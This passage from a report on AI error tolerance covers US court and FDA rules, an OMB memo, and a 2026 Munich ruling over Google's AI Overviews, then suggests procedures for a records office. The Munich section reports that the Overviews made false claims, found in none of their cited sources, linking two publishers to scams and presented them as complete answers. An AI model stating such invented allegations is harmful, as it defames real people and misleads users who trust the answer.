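Court rules mostly keep AI at the drafting level. In US federal courts, Rule 11 makes the person who signs a filing responsible for a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. It sets no tolerated error rate, so a lawyer can't defend citing an invented case by showing that the tool is right 99.9% of the time. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) lets the amount of checking in other work depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts and found them accurate may not have to read all the others. This is close to sampled review, but the opinion doesn't give a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

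US rules on medical devices come closer to a plan for requalification. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for changes to a device that uses AI. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

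A records office can write down its tests in the same way, but it can't describe the changes, because the model's developer decides those. The FDA guidance also guards against gradual decline. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. An office should likewise hold every new version to the original limit. If it accepted upgrades that were each 0.2 percentage points worse than the version before, five of them could raise the error rate by one percentage point.

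Public-sector guidance tends to require testing without saying how good the result must be. In its 2025 memo M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it doesn't meet minimum practices. An agency could use the schedule above to set numerical standards for those duties.

Courts have also begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI tells the public. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements because they made claims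 that appeared in none of the cited pages.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers, because the Overviews read as complete answers and carried no warning. Google also said that an update had removed the false texts, but the court said they could come back and ordered Google not to repeat them, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. A search still produced a similar text eight days after the publishers' lawyer first complained.

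The ruling is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The publishers also lost on two of the statements they complained about. Vetrugno argues that the principle extends to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public, and he cites related decisions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. If he is right, a low error rate would not protect an institution from liability to a person its model defames, and the cost of an error in the break-even formula should include legal claims.

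The case also suggests two additions to the schedule. A complaint about a false statement should reach someone who can block the answer the same day, without waiting for the monthly error count. Staff should then add the query that produced the false statement to the permanent test set, so they can check whether each new version repeats it.
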